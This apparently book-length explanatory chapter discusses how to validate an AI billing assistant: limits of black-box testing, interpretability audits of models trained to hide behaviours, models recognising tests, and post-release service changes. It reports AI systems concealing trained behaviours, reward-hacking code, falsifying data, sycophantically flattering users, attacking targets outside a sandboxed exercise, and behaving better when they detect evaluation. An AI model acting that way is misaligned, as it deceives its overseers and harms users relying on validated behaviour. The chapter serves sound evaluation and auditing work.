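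Training a frontier model dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so the newer evidence comes from small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training text described distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities but didn't give their coordinates. Yang and Park then taught each model to calculate the angle between two lines that join cities. In every training example for this task, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The key test used examples that combined cities from both groups.

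After initial training, all the models were within 5% of one another on the standard measure of error. After the second stage, the typical model correctly answered 89% of new questions of the kind it had practised. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and the models that did badly had done as well on the practised kind as those that did better. Choosing models by their initial error hardly helped. The 10% of models with the lowest initial error included two of the 15 best, about as many as a random draw would.

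Yang and Park also tried to turn a poor model into a good one. When they trained it to imitate a good model's outputs, the two agreed on the most likely next character about 83% of the time, but the poor model got only about 7% of the mixed questions right. Training it to imitate the good model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, raised accuracy to about 28%. So close agreement on ordinary text did not mean that the two models would learn the new task equally well.

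These models are tiny and their world is artificial, but Yang and Park found similar differences in ten public versions of Pythia, a small language model trained on ordinary text. After the same further training, accuracy on questions that required combining two known facts ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller size and from 30% to 54% for the larger. They say it is unknown whether the effect persists in much larger models.

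Other work gives some reason to expect more stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs across five sizes of Pythia and found highly consistent training behaviour, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grow more alike late in training, while those of smaller models do not. But the agreement was less reliable on infrequent words and words that carry content than on common, grammatical ones. If the same holds for the model behind the billing assistant, two versions would differ most on questions like those about an obscure fee, which a test is also least likely to include.

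### A worst-case bound on the error

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that a test can identify a class of models that behave alike under the test, but not which model in that class the company has. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an estimate of risk can be as a result.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test on trips with almost no snow. A customer in a snowy region then uses it in snow nearly every day. Let ε be the probability that a random test includes the condition, here snow, and δ the probability that it occurs in use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except under this condition. The condition raises the unsafe model's average loss, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by *L*. If a loss of 1 means a serious failure,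 then *L* = 1 means that the unsafe model always fails in snow and the safe one never fails at all.

1. A random test can reveal a difference between the models only if it includes the condition, which has a probability of at most ε.
2. The chance that *m* independent tests all miss the condition is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. If they do, both models produce the same test record.
3. The models' true risks in use differ by at least δ*L*. Whatever single figure the evaluator reports is at least δ*L*/2 away from one of the two.
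4. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, an evaluator with an uninformative record will be on the wrong side half the time. The expected error is therefore at least ½ × δ*L*/2 × (1 − ε)ᵐ, or (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. The error for the less favourable of the two models cannot be smaller than this average.

Suppose the condition occurs in one test in 100,000 but in a tenth of actual use, so ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.1. Let *L* be 1 and the number of tests 10,000. The probability that no test includes the condition is about 0.905, so the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. The evaluator's estimate of the failure rate will be off by an average of about 2.3 percentage points or more for at least one of the two models.

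After 10,000 clean tests, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below 0.03%, even though the unsafe model fails in 10% of actual use. The bound is still correct for the mix of situations in the test. The evaluator would need about 300,000 random tests from that mix for a 95% chance of including the condition that triggers the failures at least once.

### How much the bound should worry a validator

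Most of the error in this example comes from the gap between ε and δ. If the evaluator draws the tests from actual use, ε and δ are equal, and the same four steps give a bound of at most about 0.09*L*/*m*, however common the condition is. For 10,000 tests this is 0.000009, roughly 2,500 times smaller than before. A condition that affects a tenth of real conversations would show up almost at once in a random sample of them. A large error of this kind therefore requires both an opaque model and a test that under-represents a condition that matters in use. The test may do so if the company has no real conversations to sample or if its customers later change.

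The bound is also a worst case. Srivastava notes that it does not imply that typical trained models contain such a condition. His two models are identical except under the condition, where they differ completely. In the experiments with random seeds, where nobody planted anything, the differences were a matter of degree. The theorem shows what 10,000 random tests cannot rule out, but not how likely the company's assistant is to have the problem.

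Testers can also choose their inputs. A tester who thinks of snow can take the car to the mountains on the first day, so the calculation for random tests no longer applies. Srivastava proves a different bound for this case, (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε). He scatters the dangerous condition over the possible inputs by a random rule, so that no input is a better guess than any other. Each test then has a probability ε of hitting the condition, and *m* tests together have a probability of at most *m*ε.

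With the same figures as before, this bound is about 0.000002, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It is so small because a randomly scattered condition is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so users will seldom meet one that testers can't find. A condition that is common in use usually has a pattern that somebody could think of, such as snow or a customer with two accounts. Deliberate concealment is an exception, since cryptographic constructions can hide a behaviour from any feasible test.

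Srivastava concludes that these limits do not apply to an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals using a probe, a detector that reads the model's activations and signals whether the condition is present. But by his definitions, this evaluator may also draw samples from actual use, which the other two kinds of evaluator may not, so the comparison changes both access to the internals and access to those samples.

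A calculation suggests that the samples matter more than the probe. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, and the evaluator wants to know the failure rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Srivastava's formula gives about 385,000 samples from use and as many from the test mix. If the evaluator ignored the probe and scored random conversations from use, the same statistical inequality he uses shows that about 4,600 would be enough. His figure is a sufficient number, not a minimum, and the probe might still help where scoring real conversations is difficult. But his method also has to use the test mix to estimate how badly the model does under the condition, and the condition hardly appears there. The theorem therefore does not establish that inner access alone solves the problem.

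### What reading the internals adds today

In principle, access to a model's weights could do much more. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of working out from a trained model's weights how often it will fail catastrophically, without having seen any such failure. So far this works only for much simpler systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that calculates a network's average output from its weights with less computation than running the network on many samples, but the method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation, before any training.

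Access to a model's weights already helps in estimating the probability of rare failures, even when nobody understands how the model works. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods on small models. Searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from activations, and both did better than plain sampling. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues also needs the weights.

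Interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a model's internal activations represent, have a mixed record. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested several on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They had trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if one of the guesses was right.

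With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on average on models trained more strongly against admitting their behaviour.

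The agent sometimes got good evidence from inside a model but did not use it well. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. A tool found internal features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with the same tool, compared with one of 16 without it. Two tools that only varied the prompts achieved 15 of 16.

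Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 contest in which testing from outside was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. But many apparent gains from access to a model's internals may come from comparing it with weak questioning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate those gains from real ones. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each model saw ten facts about a case, such as a car's price and colour, and its rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

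An automated auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In some conditions it also received the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| What the auditor received | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
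|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, was the most useful tool when the model's explanation was false or missing. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, did not help. Neither did circuit tracing, which maps how such features lead to an output. Zhong and colleagues report that several of the unhelpful tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input, not which ones the model used.

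Relevance patching had an advantage of about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions, and the advantage shrank as the auditor saw more. Access to the model's internals therefore partly substituted for more tests. For rules that used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. But relevance patching was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at predicting decisions, and validators can use the facts it identifies to choose their next tests.

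How much a tool helps also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of medical models with planted biases, all three interpretability tools helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them lowered the agent's recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviours through narrow additional training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find because such training changes a small, readable part of the model.

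Yang and Park's small models give some evidence about differences that arose naturally. Before the second stage of training, the researchers measured how well they could read the answer to the new task from each model's activations. The top tenth of models by this measure included seven of the 15 that later did best, compared with two when the researchers chose by initial error, but it still missed more than half of the good models.

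Developers have begun to use these tools. Anthropic experimented with several of them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, including sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models that describe another model's activations in words). The company with the billing assistant can't do this if it rents its model over the internet. Even with full access, finding a hidden behaviour would not show how often it causes a serious failure, which is what the 2.5% limit concerns. But the assessors could use the finding to choose what to test. If a tool showed that the assistant's advice depends on the customer's postcode, they could run the same disputes with different postcodes and count the failures.

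## Models that can tell a test from real use

Every conversation testers run is a test, so they can't vary that condition as they can vary the postcode in a dispute. If the model can tell tests from real use and behaves better when it detects a test, testers will measure the better behaviour, however many conversations they run.

A short calculation shows when this matters. Let *b* be the assistant's failure rate in conversations that it takes for tests, and *u* its failure rate in all others. It takes a share *a* of test conversations for tests, and by mistake also a share *r* of real ones. If the requests are otherwise alike, the measured failure rate is *ab* + (1 − *a*)*u*, and the rate in use is *rb* + (1 − *r*)*u*. Subtracting the rate in use from the measured rate gives the error of the validation:

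(*a* − *r*) × (*b* − *u*)

Suppose the assistant classifies 99% of test conversations and 5% of real ones as tests. Suppose also that it fails seriously in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 3% of the others. The validators will measure a serious failure rate of 1.02%, but customers will experience a rate of 2.9%, which is over the company's limit of 2.5%. This gap disappears if the classification doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, or if the assistant classifies the same share of test and real conversations as tests.

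Some studies assess whether a model can detect a test by asking it whether a transcript comes from one. Others count how often a model remarks, unprompted, on the test in its reasoning. A few examine whether it then acts differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the need to distinguish these measures. Only a change in behaviour, *b* − *u*, biases a validation directly. Detection and unprompted remarks are evidence about *a*, the share of tests in which such a change could occur.

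### Telling tests apart when asked

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine frontier models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests. The best AUC among the nine was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the exercise with newer models.

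Li and colleagues used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Twelve models had AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

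These figures depend on the question asked and on the real conversations used for comparison. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive for the request, but more than 89% when asked where the transcript came from. In another experiment, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, and the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. A study that compares its tests with another developer's conversations may therefore be measuring differences in style.

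Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation between tests and real use in their work on deployment simulation at OpenAI. They gave complete transcripts written by GPT-5.2 to separate copies of that model and asked whether each was a test. The copies labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The result was the same for public and private tests, so the model could identify a test without having seen it during training.

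The copies' reasoning suggests that they relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The billing assistant's testers would give the same kind of cue if they numbered their disputes or listed the possible answers.

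Li and colleagues treat detection on request as an upper bound on unprompted detection, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested, and that the question doesn't make it suspicious. The question would change the AUC if it raised the scores of ambiguous real transcripts more than others, but not if it raised all scores equally.

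Evidence from inside models also makes the upper bound less secure. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked for signs that the activations of 11 fairly small models distinguished tests from real use, then asked the models directly. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the internal signal had an AUC of 0.79, but the model answered correctly only 47.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. A model's wrong answers therefore don't show that it lacks the information.

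The internal figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the network's best-performing layer, and they don't show that the model uses the information. Nor did they rise steadily with model size. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUC fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.7 for internal signals in all six models it covers.

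### Remarks in the model's own reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% of test runs over that model's training.

Developers usually count these remarks by having another model read the reasoning. The table's figures for OpenAI's models come from Williams and colleagues and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The simulated coding tasks come from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for strategic deception, ran its own scenarios. The three groups of rows use different methods, so the figures are comparable only within a group.

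| Model and setting | Samples with a remark about being in a test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, real chats | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2, alignment tests | 1.2–26.8% |
| Several models, original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | 41.1% |
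| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |

Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it stays honest when a lie would help it finish a task. GPT-5.2 remarked on being tested at least 67 times as often in these tests as in real chats. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and thinks that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safest to assume that later Astra models will always recognise tests.

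OpenAI also counts a broader category called metagaming, in which the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. GPT-5.2 did this in 62% to 76% of alignment-test samples and in 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself. In one of GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity tests, most of the metagaming was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is reasonable to ask when a task is very hard.

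All these counts are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason before they answer mention being tested in fewer than 1% of cases. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains. A developer therefore could not conclude that a later model recognised fewer tests because it mentioned fewer.

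### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To estimate *b* − *u*, researchers have to change whether the model treats a request as a test or as real use, without changing the request itself. One way is to alter the internal activations associated with tests. Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to its computer code in tests but not in real use, so they already knew how its behaviour differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting the activations towards "real use" made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the technique can work, but not that ordinary models behave differently in tests.

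The most direct evidence about a commercial model comes from Anthropic. Its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark on tests and placed it in scenarios where it could misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that in some cases the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions. At least part of its good behaviour in those scenarios may therefore have depended on recognising that they were tests. Li and colleagues cite further evidence of this kind from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

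Altering activations can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to test recognition, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. When Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered the internal signs of test recognition in several reasoning models, the effects on safety-related behaviour varied in both size and direction, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

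The other way is to edit the model's written reasoning, which has given mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed passages about being in a test and found that this changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Both findings may be right, because covert actions and ordinary answers are different outcomes. Models that remark on tests often behave more safely, but this correlation is weak evidence of cause, since an obvious trap could prompt both the remark and the caution.

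Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the rate of 60 in 499 overstates the danger in real use.

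The institute has not settled this and is running further experiments. It notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models acted outside their limits after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated. Misclassifying real use as a test causes such a model to fail in real use, so validators need to know *r* as well as *a*.

### Whether recognition voids a validation

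Conventional tests are easy to identify, and real conversations seldom look like tests, so *a* − *r* can be close to 1. Nobody has a reliable general estimate of *b* − *u*, and more tests of the same kind won't provide one. A sceptic can therefore argue that a clean result supports no claim about how the model will behave with customers.

Apollo came close to this position with GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual calculation, the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate is just over 0.25%. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another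 case, reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment for the same reason.

Recognising a test does not affect the result if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test. In the error formula, *b* − *u* is then zero, even if the model identifies every test. The same paper cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues (2026) that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. But someone still has to show that the particular model's behaviour stays the same.

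A common check is to discard the samples in which a model remarks on being tested and recalculate the result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this when it compared two ways of giving 15 models a hint, and no model's difference between the two shrank by more than 0.002. OpenAI did the same with 54,218 simulated coding tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% after OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model remarked on being tested.

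If models recognised tests at random, recognition at the rates in the table could hide only a limited number of failures. Astra had 34 serious flags, or 0.063% of the tasks. If it never misbehaved in the 9.6% of tasks where it remarked on a test, but would otherwise have misbehaved there as often as elsewhere, its true rate would be 0.063%/0.904, or about 0.069%. Even at the 50.6% in Apollo's tests, the true rate would be only about twice the measured one. These estimates assume that recognition is random, but a scenario that offers a strong temptation is probably also one of the easiest to recognise as a trap, so the missing failures may be concentrated there. If the model also recognised some tests without remarking on them, more failures would be missing.

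It also matters whether the model has recognised what is being tested or only that it is in a test. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard cybersecurity exercises, which any capable model could tell were exercises. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, although its reasoning in these tests included thoughts about how the trap was built. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. When OpenAI checks whether recognition undermined such a result, it doesn't count general awareness of being in a test as awareness of the trap.

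Recognizing a test is less likely to change a model's results on tests of ability than on tests of conduct. The correct fee for a cancelled contract is the same in an exam as in service, and a model normally has no reason to calculate it differently. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 never remarked during tests of ability that its alignment was being tested, although copies of the model identified nearly all of these tasks as tests. However, a model may deliberately score low, or use its knowledge that a task is a benchmark to cheat. The billing assistant's serious failures include wrong advice about bills, which is a failure of ability, and false reports that a dispute is resolved, which is a failure of conduct. A test that finds no false reports therefore needs more supporting evidence than one that finds no wrong advice.

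The remaining reply is to make tests harder to recognise, which brings *a* closer to *r*. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. The copies would therefore have classed at most 14% of the simulated conversations as tests. That would make *a* − *r* at most about 0.09, compared with about 0.94 for conventional tests. In the example at the start of this section, the error would shrink from 1.9 percentage points to less than 0.2.

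In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, but a developer validating a new model has to use conversations with an old one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remains detectable even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. This mismatch seems to matter little for chat. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations that had begun with GPT-5.2, it remarked on being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 after release.

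The evidence for agents is less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 9.6% on simulated coding tasks is about 13 times the rate on the original tasks. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the gap may only reflect how readily Astra makes such remarks. OpenAI puts more weight on its realism check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, now the judge, mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing and is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't measure what Astra notices.

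The company can test its own assistant for this problem without access to the model's internals. It could run real disputes in the customers' own words, then comparable ones with an obvious test cue added, such as a question number and a marking scheme. It would need roughly 770 independent conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%. If the rates differ, the assistant is responding to the cue, and the company should base its estimate on the disputes without it. If they don't, the company has ruled out a large effect of that cue, though the assistant may still respond to others.

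## What changes after validation in the system, its users and its surroundings

Suppose the assessors sample enough real disputes, find that an obvious test cue makes no difference, and accept the billing assistant in March. Their evidence describes the assistant and its customers as they were then. If the company still relies on that evidence in September, it is assuming the sixth premise, that nothing relevant has changed since March.

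A new model or system prompt can change how often the assistant fails on each kind of dispute, and customers can bring a different mix of disputes. Events outside the service can also cause more failures, even if the assistant's replies stay the same. If the company raises its late fee on 1 July and nobody updates the documents, replies that quote the old fee become wrong.

### What has to stay the same

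Researchers who look for changes in AI services disagree about what counts as a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines a change as a difference in the model's parameters, although its list of possible changes includes a new system prompt, which does not alter the parameters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a stricter standard, under which two services are the same only if they have the same distribution of responses to every prompt. By this standard, even moving a model to different chips can count as a change.

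The company's claim requires less than that. A change matters to the claim only if it could push the rate of serious failures above 2.5%. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so the company needs to know about small changes too. The table gives an example for each part of the assistant:

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further, or stores its weights less precisely to save money (quantization) |
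| System prompt | Someone adds a line asking for shorter answers |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The provider lowers the default amount of reasoning before an answer |
| Retrieval | A clerk uploads a new tariff |
| Tools and permissions | The company lets the assistant issue refunds |
| Memory | The assistant starts to keep notes on past conversations |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks some correct answers |
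| Routing | At busy times, some requests go to a cheaper model |
| Serving software and hardware | An engineer installs a new version of the software that runs the model |

The company controls some of these parts and the provider controls others. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that providers of closed models rarely disclose quantization, hardware or software versions. A model's name may also refer to several versions. GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. Choosing a dated version helps, but providers eventually retire old ones, and then nobody can repeat the tests. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed-model provider that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives assurances of both.

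### Frozen weights and new versions

In an ordinary chat service, answering a question doesn't change the language model's weights. The model can use what a customer wrote five minutes ago because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Some services also save notes about a user and add them to later prompts. Both practices change the model's input without changing its weights.

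A model's weights change when its developer trains it further and deploys the new version. Users can influence that training through their ratings, as they did with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. This one combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

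Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked fine, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and released the new version.

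OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, someone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have used the old version, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

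### Changes around the same model

A few lines of instructions can change a service as much as new weights. In July 2025, xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. xAI said that a code update, live for 16 hours, had accidentally added old instructions to the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI blamed, including one describing the chatbot as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and another telling it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

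Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a clearer case because Anthropic checked the model separately. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the product. The programming interface, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make answers faster. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
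- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later included one on which the line lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

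The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, a state a short test never reaches. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff and the public were using different builds of the product. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms described in the two match closely.

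### Faults in the machinery

Requests to an unchanged model can also be sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers increased the number of errors, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the period.

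The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. The third fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

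Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

An invented example shows why a fault like the first is hard to detect from average results. Suppose the billing assistant fails seriously in 1.5% of normal conversations and 10% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of conversations are misrouted, the overall rate is 1.57%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1.5%, the company would need about 500,000 scored conversations from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the overall rate is 2.9%, over the limit.

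An average failure rate also doesn't show how unevenly failures are spread across users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a user's request reached the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. In the example, some customers would face a failure rate close to 10% while the average barely changed.

### How customers can check whether a model has changed

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of changes in a commercial language model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, but did better on questions that require combining several facts.

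The study showed that a service could change greatly within three months, but many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in 2023 that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model could score highly by calling every number prime. A large drop in the score could therefore mean that the model had switched its usual answer and had never been good at the task. Chauvin and colleagues object instead that the versions were openly different. The study therefore did not show that a provider had secretly changed a version it presented as fixed.

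Chauvin and colleagues looked for such silent changes using the log probabilities that some services return with each answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, which are words or word fragments.

1. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities.
2. The customer repeats this several times and averages the results for each token, because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed.
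3. Later, the customer does the same again and calculates the average difference between the old and new values.
4. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the customer mixes the two sets of results, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

This works because further training usually alters all the weights, which slightly shifts the model's output probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. In experiments on five small models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary further training. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of training that makes much smaller changes to the model. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions.

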